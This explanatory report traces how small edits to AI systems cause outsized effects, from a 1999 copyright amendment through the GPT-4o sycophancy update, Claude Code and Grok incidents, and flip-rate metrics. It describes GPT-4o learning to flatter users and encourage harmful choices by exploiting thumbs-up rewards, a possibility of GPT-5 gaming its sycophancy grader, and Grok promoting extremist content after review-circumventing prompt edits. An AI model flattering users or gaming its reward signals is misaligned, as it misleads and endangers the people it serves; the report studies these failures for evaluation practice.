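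The words became law as part of a bill on satellite television. *The "Work Made for Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000"* (Jeweler, 2001) places them under the bill's "Technical Amendments" title. At a hearing in May 2000, the subcommittee's chairman, Howard Coble, said that two staff members had raised the idea a few days before House and Senate negotiators finished the bill (House Judiciary Committee, *United States Copyright Office and Sound Recordings as Work Made for Hire*, 2000). He said the other staff had a chance to review it and nobody objected. Congress had held no hearing on the change, and no committee had gone through it line by line.

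By then the satellite bill was part of a much larger spending package. Howard Berman, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, recalled that a union official called him on 18 November with musicians' objections and faxed him a law firm's letter. The House approved the package half an hour after the fax, and the Senate approved it that night.

Berman and his colleagues had seen evidence that work-for-hire clauses were standard in recording contracts. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, had confirmed that companies and artists customarily registered recordings as works made for hire. This evidence showed only what people in the business did. The office accepts such registrations without checking whether they meet the legal requirements. Coble had called the amendment "merely codifying existing practice", yet he acknowledged that the statute had not recognised recordings in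 this way before 1999.

Such hurried changes were not unusual. Berman reminded the musicians that he had recently helped celebrities whose names others were registering as internet addresses. He got that fix through the House with very little discussion, and said he would be amazed if five members had known what was happening.

### Clarification or change

According to Peters, the record companies believed that the amendment "simply clarifies what was existing law". They argued that an album is a collective work, so each track is a contribution to one, and such contributions were already on the list. A recording can have a dozen or more authors, including the band, other musicians and the producer. The companies also worried that if one author reclaimed their rights and licensed the recording to a rival, the original company could no longer sell it exclusively.

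Some performers' representatives replied that an album of songs by a single artist is not a collective work. No court had ruled on this question, though several had remarked that sound recordings as such were not among the nine categories.

Marybeth Peters, the Register, told the subcommittee that this was "a substantive amendment to the law". It added a category, and matching the industry's practice did not make it technical if that practice did not match the law. Even if the companies were right about albums, people were beginning to download single songs, and a song released by itself is harder to call a contribution to an album. The four words would make more difference as the business moved toward single songs.

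Peters objected to the amendment's label but still saw "much merit" in the amendment itself, because she took the problem of multiple authors seriously. She suggested keeping recordings on the list but letting "key contributors" reclaim their rights. Frank Sinatra or Madonna would qualify and some producers might, but a background musician would not.

The performers also worried about the word "technical" itself. A later court might infer from it that Congress believed recordings had always been eligible, and artists could then lose their claims to everything recorded since 1978. Peters thought the label carried no weight on that point. The worry was still reasonable given the later *CoBank* rule, because a court that expects technical amendments to change little can meet that expectation by deciding that the law was already the same.

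By the time of the hearing, Berman had changed his mind about the amendment and offered a test for whether a change is technical. If two groups hold different legal positions on what the law means, he wrote, an amendment that settles the question for one at the other's expense "cannot be termed technical". In his spoken remarks he limited the test to cases where both positions are reasonable. The test is useful because it does not depend on motives, which the legislators disagreed about. Berman insisted that nobody had misled him and that nobody had asked him for this change in his 18 years in Congress. John Conyers, the senior Democrat on the full committee, said that people had been seeking it for years.

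### How Congress took the words back

Berman wanted to restore the law as it stood before November 1999, but this was difficult. If Congress only deleted the four words, musicians would probably argue that it had now decided against the record companies. If Congress left any trace of the original amendment, the companies could cite it as evidence of what Congress had always believed.

Congress dealt with both problems in October 2000. The corrections act struck out "as a sound recording" and backdated the deletion to 29 November 1999, the day the words had become law. Congress also instructed courts and the Copyright Office to give neither the addition nor the deletion "any legal significance" and to read the list as if it had enacted neither. Cancelling the four words took about 150 words of instructions. The original dispute remained unresolved. Jeweler noted that Congress had added sound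 recordings to show that they were eligible, but that removing them did not show the opposite.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

These episodes are better evidence about how organisations mislabel changes than about how often AI updates go wrong. The four words of the 1999 amendment were part of a package that people were judging on other grounds, and the few who looked at them had only days to do so. An AI company can likewise combine a new model with several edits to its instructions, and reviewers will naturally concentrate on the model.

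Legislators also checked the wrong thing, a mistake that a company could easily repeat. They asked whether the amendment matched what the industry already did, when they needed to ask who would lose a right under it. The people who proposed the change apparently believed it was technical, and the others had little reason to doubt them.

Berman's test applies well to written AI policies. Suppose a policy allows an assistant to give "general medical information", and staff disagree about whether this includes standard doses. If the company then "clarifies" that doses are excluded and uses the new wording in training, people who used to get an answer will stop getting one. The company may think it has only explained what the policy always meant.

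The comparison fails when someone applies the text. In *CoBank* and *Cyan*, judges found it implausible that Congress had intended such a large change, so they read the edit narrowly. A language model works only from the current text, so it does not provide this protection. A company could add a line telling the model that the edit should leave everything else unchanged. That might help, but someone would have to measure the effect of that line too.

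Statutes also tend to leave more time for correction than model changes do. Musicians could not have reclaimed any recording under the 1978 rule until 2013, and Berman joked in 2000 that Congress had "a few weeks" to look into it. Congress repealed the amendment within a year and could declare that, legally, it had never happened. A changed model affects the next person who sends a request. The company can restore the old version, but that does not help a customer who has already followed bad advice about antibiotics.

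AI companies have a large advantage over legislatures because they can test a change before releasing it. A company can send the same thousand requests to the old and new versions of its assistant and compare the answers. Congress could not test the four words on recording contracts before voting, so it had to rely on predictions from people with an interest in the result.

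## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran several kinds of tests on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and the update did well on almost all of them. It then made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that the chatbot told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company had expected "a fairly subtle update". GPT-4o was the default model at the time, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

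### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Staff monitored the early signs over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap, which takes much less time than replacing a model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the two versions. The old one included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old instruction had not caused the sycophancy, although an employee had written that the company launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects".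 Other observers said the instruction had been in the prompt for much longer.

On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous model. According to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*, the rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable, and free users got the old model first.

The restored model had problems too. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that OpenAI replaced the April version, known internally as HH, with a late March version called GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. In March he had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood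 them as no person ever had. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, says that OpenAI restored the November 2024 version instead, but the Times account is more likely, since OpenAI had put a newer version into ChatGPT by 27 March. The rollback therefore undid the latest increase in sycophancy and left the earlier ones in place.

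### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, its engineers tested "many minor adjustments" to the training process separately, combined those that looked good, and evaluated the combined model. The candidate adjustments for the April update included better use of user feedback, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier conversations) and fresher data.

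The relevant stage of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. Engineers decide how much each one counts.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the data is useful, but people tend to like replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

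A made-up example shows how this can happen when each change looks harmless. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan and the model writes two replies, one honest and one flattering. The primary signal scores the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal scores the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. One proposed change gives the thumbs signal 30% of the total weight. Another, such as new training data for the primary signal, raises that signal's score for the flattering reply from 0.6 to 0.7.

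| Training setup | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| More lenient primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both changes | 0.71 | 0.76 |

If an engineer tried either change alone, the honest reply would win. With both changes, the flattering reply wins even if the signal that favoured honesty is still in place, and training makes flattering replies more common.

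Nathan Lambert's *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) suggests more specifically that OpenAI had probably trained a separate model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up, and that GPT-4o then learned to exploit that model. When there are several rewards, Lambert argues, training optimizes the simplest one. Users who click the thumbs buttons are rating answers to their own prompts, and Lambert quotes John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

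ChatGPT's memory feature may also have contributed. OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert points out that such features are very hard to test because testers would need to invent users with many different histories.

### What each check measured

The first group of checks was offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts. They covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI later concluded that the evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

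OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no deployment test for it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, such as people who want help hurting others. A person who asks for praise of a bad plan is not malicious, so most of these tests would not have covered that case. OpenAI also tested the model's answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

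OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one of these, HH, stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

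These trials were a poor check on this update because they measured almost the same thing the new reward encouraged. If flattery earns a thumbs-up in training, it will probably earn one in the trial too. Picking the favourite from several candidates would have made the problem worse, since the most flattering version had an advantage.

The only warning came from the least formal check, a "vibe check" in which experienced staff talk to the model at length before each launch. Some of them said the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style.

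Employees gave the Times a more damaging account. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts can both be true if the team's concern never appeared in the formal test results. But if the employees are right, people inside the company had already identified the problem, and the decision-makers could have considered more than a vague feeling.

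### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between good metrics and the subjective doubts of a few testers. It relied on the metrics, mainly because the trial users had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call". Lambert finds the mistake understandable because a release involves something like hundreds of measurements, and researchers who spend their careers improving measurable scores will naturally trust them over a hunch. With so many measurements, it is also easy to assume they cover everything important.

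Commercial pressure may have played a part. Some well-regarded people in the field suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and backed down only when users complained. Lambert disagreed, partly because people who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories had said they weren't thinking about keeping users hooked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. Both accounts could be true without anyone having wanted flattery. The people training the model may not have aimed for more frequent use, while those choosing between finished versions counted it in HH's favour.

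### What users received

Some replies were merely silly, as when ChatGPT told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential". Worse, it praised users who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. Fortune describes a screenshot in which it enthusiastically encouraged someone who felt like both "god" and a "prophet". When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, it offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

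These examples show that the model could respond this way, but not how often it did, because people share the most striking replies and some users were deliberately provoking it. The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT in 2025. This update was live for only a few days, and GG and other versions were running for most of that spring and summer, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of these cases to it.

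### What the evidence cannot settle

The update almost certainly increased sycophancy, since OpenAI admitted it against its own interest and many users complained independently. The size of the increase is unknown, because neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a figure.

The cause is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and employees similarly told the Times that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Its longer account puts more emphasis on the combination of changes. A good test of the thumbs signal would have caught the problem if that change was enough to cause it by itself, but testing the changes one at a time could never have been enough if it took several together.

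An ablation, which removes one element of a change at a time to measure what each contributes, could help separate these explanations. OpenAI would retrain the model without the thumbs signal, score it for sycophancy, and do the same for the other changes. To test the claim about combinations, it would also have to try the changes in groups. The three changes it named alone allow eight versions, including one with none of them. OpenAI has published no such experiment. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on sycophancy, among other subjects (Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026)), so more evidence may come out.

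Outsiders cannot run the comparison themselves, because OpenAI's most recent pinned snapshot of GPT-4o dates from November 2024 and the company removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, as *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published systematic measurements of the April version from the few days it was available. Later academic work can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *M-CARE* (2026), which writes up AI failures in the style of medical case reports, states as fact that a miscalibrated feedback loop caused the behaviour, but its source is OpenAI's communications. It also describes the model before the update as not pathologically sycophantic, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark about the last couple of updates.

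### Sycophancy tests since then

OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to let behavioural problems block a launch. It has also changed what it measures. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 against 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones, compared with the most recent GPT-4o. These figures therefore do not measure the change from HH. OpenAI does not explain how much the test's scoring differs from the scoring used in training. If the two are close, the result partly shows that the model learned to get high scores from its grader, much as GPT-4o learned to get thumbs-up ratings from users.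 In October 2025 OpenAI added further evaluations, including one for emotional reliance.

Independent tests of other versions also suggest uneven progress. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared a later GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and found less sycophancy in GPT-5, but still nearly one instance per turn. *DelusionEval* (2026) measured how often models show behaviours linked to users' delusions. The rate rose from 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's sycophancy rate, however, only fell back to roughly GPT-4 Turbo's level, at about 21%.

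Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one. The answer depends on whether the test also measures the opposite failure, withholding support that a person deserves. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models on 390 scenarios that invite flattery and 110 in which some validation is the right response. A system prompt that told the models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, so a team that tested only for flattery would have recorded it as an improvement for every model. But the prompt also raised every model's failure rate on the other 110 scenarios, from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

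## Changes to prompts, defaults and serving software

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's weights when it retrained the model for the April 2025 update, but companies have also greatly altered their systems' behaviour without changing the weights. The best-documented case is that of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which is a harness like OpenAI's Codex. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem (a published account of what went wrong and why) dated 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The model had not changed, and customers who used it through the API saw no difference.

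### A lower default for reasoning effort

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 with the default reasoning effort set to high. The model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and the extra tokens counted toward users' limits. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

Anthropic knew that a lower level generally means worse output. Its internal tests had found "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks, and it explained its reasons to users in a dialog box.

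Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a startup notice and an on-screen selector to make the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April it restored the high default and acknowledged that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

Nothing malfunctioned, and the tests correctly showed that quality would fall, but Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind. The tests may also have understated the loss, because programmers notice an assistant's failures mostly on hard problems, where extra thinking probably helps most. Anthropic gives no figure for "slightly", so outsiders cannot tell how large the loss was.

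### A saving that erased the model's reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has access to the reasons for its previous edits at each step. To avoid reprocessing a long conversation every time, Anthropic's servers cache the text they have already processed and discard it after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after that is charged for the whole conversation again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation, where one message after an hour's break would use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

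On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change intended to make Claude Code more efficient. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, to make the next request cheaper, and then go back to sending the full history. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude to repair a login page, goes to lunch and returns 70 minutes later. Claude Code was designed to drop the morning's reasoning at that point and keep all the reasoning that followed. Because of the bug, every later request made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. By mid-afternoon the model's context included all the edits it had made since lunch, but the reasons for only the last of them. If the programmer sent a message while the model was using a tool, the reasoning behind the current step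 was dropped too. The repeated deletions also made the cached text useless, and Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected. For some of those users, the change therefore probably used more of their allowance than it saved.

The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displays thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. They later asked two models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

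Anthropic calls a session left idle for an hour a "corner case". Willison (2026) disagrees in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. He had 11 such sessions open at the time, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. He is a heavy user and not typical, but heavy users rely on the product most. A test that always opens a new session would also never trigger the bug.

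### A limit of 25 words

Before releasing Opus 4.7, Anthropic noticed that the model wrote a lot, which made it smarter on hard problems but used more tokens. To shorten the output, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and limit final answers to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic shipped the instruction with the model on 16 April.

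While investigating the earlier complaints, Anthropic ran ablations on individual lines of the prompt, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

The postmortem does not explain how the line caused the damage. One plausible mechanism is that the model uses the text between tool calls to record what it has found and what it plans to do next. If it leaves out a note to save words, it may lack information it needs later.

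The 3% figure calls for some caution because Anthropic does not name the evaluation or give a margin of error, and a team that runs many evaluations should expect a few scores to fall by chance. The drop appeared in both models, which makes chance less likely. Anthropic has shown elsewhere that the memory available on the test machine can also determine which models pass a coding task. On one task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science tools, and a machine with a tight memory limit runs out before they have written any of the solution. A small difference in scores between two prompts is therefore weak evidence of a real effect unless both were tested on identical machines.

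Anthropic writes that this one line had an "outsized effect", but also that it hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Both can be true, because removing a line shows how much it matters given the rest of the prompt. The same line might have been harmless in the prompt of a month earlier.

A Reddit user claimed that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. InfoQ treats this as confirmed and takes the success of the user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. Both conclusions seem too strong. The user quotes the words "short and concise", which do not appear in the line Anthropic removed and may come from another instruction. The workaround also targeted five problems at once, including the model's training, so an improvement would not show that the brevity instructions were the cause.

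### How the schedules hid the causes

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. Its own staff's use and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems either. The dates show why the complaints were so confusing:

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Erased reasoning | Word limits |
|---|---|---|---|
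| 4 to 25 March | Active | – | – |
| 26 March to 6 April | Active | Active | – |
| 7 to 9 April | – | Active | – |
| 10 to 15 April | – | – | – |
| 16 to 20 April | – | – | Active |

Two hypothetical users would notice these changes at different times. Ana sets the effort level to high herself and opens a new session for every task, so she notices nothing until 16 April. Ben leaves the defaults alone and returns to the same session after lunch each day. For him, Claude Code gets worse on 4 March and again on 26 March. It improves somewhat on 7 April and recovers fully once he installs the fix of 10 April.

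In late March, Ana would have told Ben that he was imagining things. If Anthropic had asked Ben on 8 April whether restoring the old default had helped, he would have said that Claude Code was still forgetful, and the company might have concluded that the effort setting had never been the problem. The word limits arrived on the same day as a new model, so anyone who noticed a decline could easily have blamed the model.

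One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching problems first toward editing code straight away. According to InfoQ, the postmortem does not confirm everything in this audit, but the symptoms Laurenzo found are consistent with it. Some users told Fortune they had felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's first response, which implied that nothing was wrong.

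### Three serving faults in 2025

Anthropic had published a similar postmortem seven months earlier, about faults in August and September 2025. Those faults were in the lower-level software that runs the model on the company's machines, so they also affected API customers.

The first fault was in routing. On 5 August Anthropic's system began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a much longer context window. On 29 August engineers changed how they spread traffic across servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

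On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page on the company's status site, had described this fault as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That fits the first figure but gives a poor idea of how many people were affected, since about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A low rate per request can affect many people. If each session has a 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who opens 50 sessions has about a one in three chance of hitting the fault. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people were affected repeatedly. The fault was much rarer for customers who bought the same model through Amazon or Google, where the peak rates were 0.18% and less than 0.0004% respectively.

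On 25 August, a misconfiguration of the servers that use Google's AI chips (TPUs) caused the second fault. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious errors.

The third bug affected the step where the software narrows Claude's options for the next token to the most likely ones. Anthropic computed the probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the TPUs work natively with 32 bits, and the compiler (the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip) converted some steps to 32 bits. In 16 bits, for example, 0.3004 and 0.3010 both round to about 0.3008, while in 32 bits they stay different. Two steps of the calculation could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely, and the software sometimes dropped the most likely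 token from the options.

Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 they rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method's designers had accepted that it might make mistakes among the least likely tokens, but with certain settings it dropped the most likely ones.

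This last bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran beside it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting what it called a "minor efficiency impact".

Anthropic's evaluations had missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's change in traffic, which the company regarded as routine. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on single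 pieces of code, and pointed out that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed results for a person to read.

### Grok's prompts

Anthropic approved each of the changes described above. Employees at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, in ways the company later disowned.

In February 2025 someone added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Several users found the line because xAI let them see the prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a senior engineer at xAI, blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He said the company reverted the edit as soon as people pointed it out.

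The second edit had a more visible effect. Early on 14 May, Grok began replying to people on X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an account of attacks on white farmers. These replies stopped within hours. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company already reviewed prompt changes, but that whoever made this one had "circumvented" the review.

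Grok also questioned the Holocaust's death toll that month. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), sent in July, legislators understood that xAI had blamed the May edit and asked whether it had gone through the company's usual tests.

On the night of 7 July, xAI updated some code that Grok depended on, and the bot went on to praise Hitler and repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories. The code was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes a statement in which the company said the update had brought back a set of retired instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* explains that, with these instructions, Grok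 drew on existing posts on X even when they contained extremist views.

Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This is consistent with xAI's later account, since the old instructions may have made the bot too compliant, but Musk gave no indication that the company's own update was responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had promised after the May incident to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

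That rule could not have prevented the July incident, because a software update introduced the harmful text without anyone having to edit the prompt.

### Authorised edits, unauthorised edits and bugs

| Change | Kind | How the company described it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's default effort, 2026 | Authorised edit | Slightly lower intelligence, much faster |
| Claude Code's word limits, 2026 | Authorised edit | No regressions in testing |
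| Claude Code's reasoning history, 2026 | Bug in an authorised change | An efficiency improvement |
| Claude's traffic balancing, 2025 | Authorised change that spread an existing bug | Routine |
| Grok's prompt, February and May 2025 | Unauthorised edits | Violations of its culture or policies |
| Grok's code, July 2025 | Bug in a software update | An update with unintended effects |

Few of these companies called their change minor. Anthropic came closest with the change to default effort, where it had measured a small loss, and with the traffic change, which it described as routine only afterwards. xAI never played down the Grok edits this way. The incidents are therefore good evidence that a small edit can have a large effect, but weaker evidence about what companies mean when they call a change small.

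These kinds of change also call for different remedies. Access controls can stop an employee from editing a prompt on their own, but they would not have prevented the word limits, which Anthropic had approved after weeks of testing. Better software tests might have caught the erased reasoning, but they would not have shown how users felt about medium effort.

### A search that cleared most of the suspects

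Codex users made similar complaints in the autumn of 2025, around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model. OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to spend a week proposing causes and testing them one by one. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that they found several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose made it switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

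Some of the decline may have come from changes in how people used Codex, which can lower performance even when the developer changes nothing. Tests confirmed that performance fell each time Codex replaced a long conversation with a summary, and a growing share of sessions were long enough to be summarised. Users were also connecting more outside tools.

The engineers also found changes that seemed harmless. They compared the exact tokens that Codex had sent to the model over several months and found two extra newline characters around the description of its tools. They concluded that the newlines made no difference, although stray spaces had shifted the scores of the much smaller Phi-4-mini. They also tested two months of prompt changes and concluded that these had caused no harm.

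Companies rarely publish results like these, which usefully balance a list of failures, but the results are only as reliable as the tests behind them. Anthropic's word limits also passed every evaluation for weeks, until the company ran a broader set. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, reports that OpenAI's search missed at least one fault. The fault was in a security step that ran before the main program started. OpenAI had shipped it on 1 October and was still shipping it when the investigation came out on 31 October. The developer reported the cause, with benchmarks, on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed within days.

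### What postmortems leave out

A good postmortem is the best evidence of how a change caused harm. Outsiders could see that Claude Code had become forgetful, but only Anthropic could find the setting that made the API discard reasoning at every turn. The company can also rerun the old and new versions side by side, as it did with the word limits.

Postmortems are poor evidence of how often such changes cause problems, because a company writes one only after someone has noticed a problem and engineers have traced it. If one company makes ten harmful changes in a year and another makes a hundred, but each notices and explains only three, they look equally careful. A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings can even look worse than one that does neither.

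The record for the second half of 2026 is thin in the same way. OpenAI's image-encoding bug in September is a confirmed case. That month, a ChatGPT user wrote in *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems* that answers from GPT-5.6 Sol had suddenly got worse, and mentioned that others suspected OpenAI of sending their requests to a smaller model. The user admitted having no way to verify this. The apparent decline could be a routing fault like Anthropic's, a deliberate change or a run of bad answers, and only OpenAI has the records to determine which.

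Harm is also easier to miss in some settings. After the April postmortem, Reddit users complained that Claude Code was handing parts of their work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. They could see this only in detailed logs, and Anthropic's postmortem does not discuss it. One user pointed out that a person working interactively notices a drop in quality and can correct course, whereas in an automated pipeline it may stay hidden "until 3 tasks downstream".

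Anthropic found the 3% drop caused by the word limits because it was already looking for the cause of other complaints. Without the lower default and the erased reasoning, it would have had much less reason to run the broader tests, and the word limits might still be in the prompt.

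## Experiments on small changes to models and prompts

Researchers have run experiments on the wording of prompts, the numerical precision of models and short periods of extra training. They make one small change, hold everything else fixed and measure the result. This also lets them learn how often small changes do nothing, which is hard to learn from postmortems because those start from a complaint and work back to the cause.

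### Answer flips

Most of these experiments use a test with known answers. Suppose an old and a new version of a model both take a test of 1,000 items:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 800 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 100 |

Each version gets 850 of the 1,000 items right, so accuracy is 85% both times. But 100 items are answer flips, which only one version answered correctly. Of these, 50 are gains, which only the new version got right, and 50 are losses, which only the old version got right. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on low-precision computation, defines the change in accuracy as gains minus losses, divided by the number of items, which here is (50 − 50) / 1,000, or zero. The flip rate adds gains and losses instead, which gives (50 + 50) / 1,000, or 10%.

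Researchers count flips in different ways, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, counts only the losses, which it calls negative flips, and divides them by the total number of items. That gives 5% in this example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides the losses by the number of items the old version got right, which gives 50 / 850, or 5.9%.

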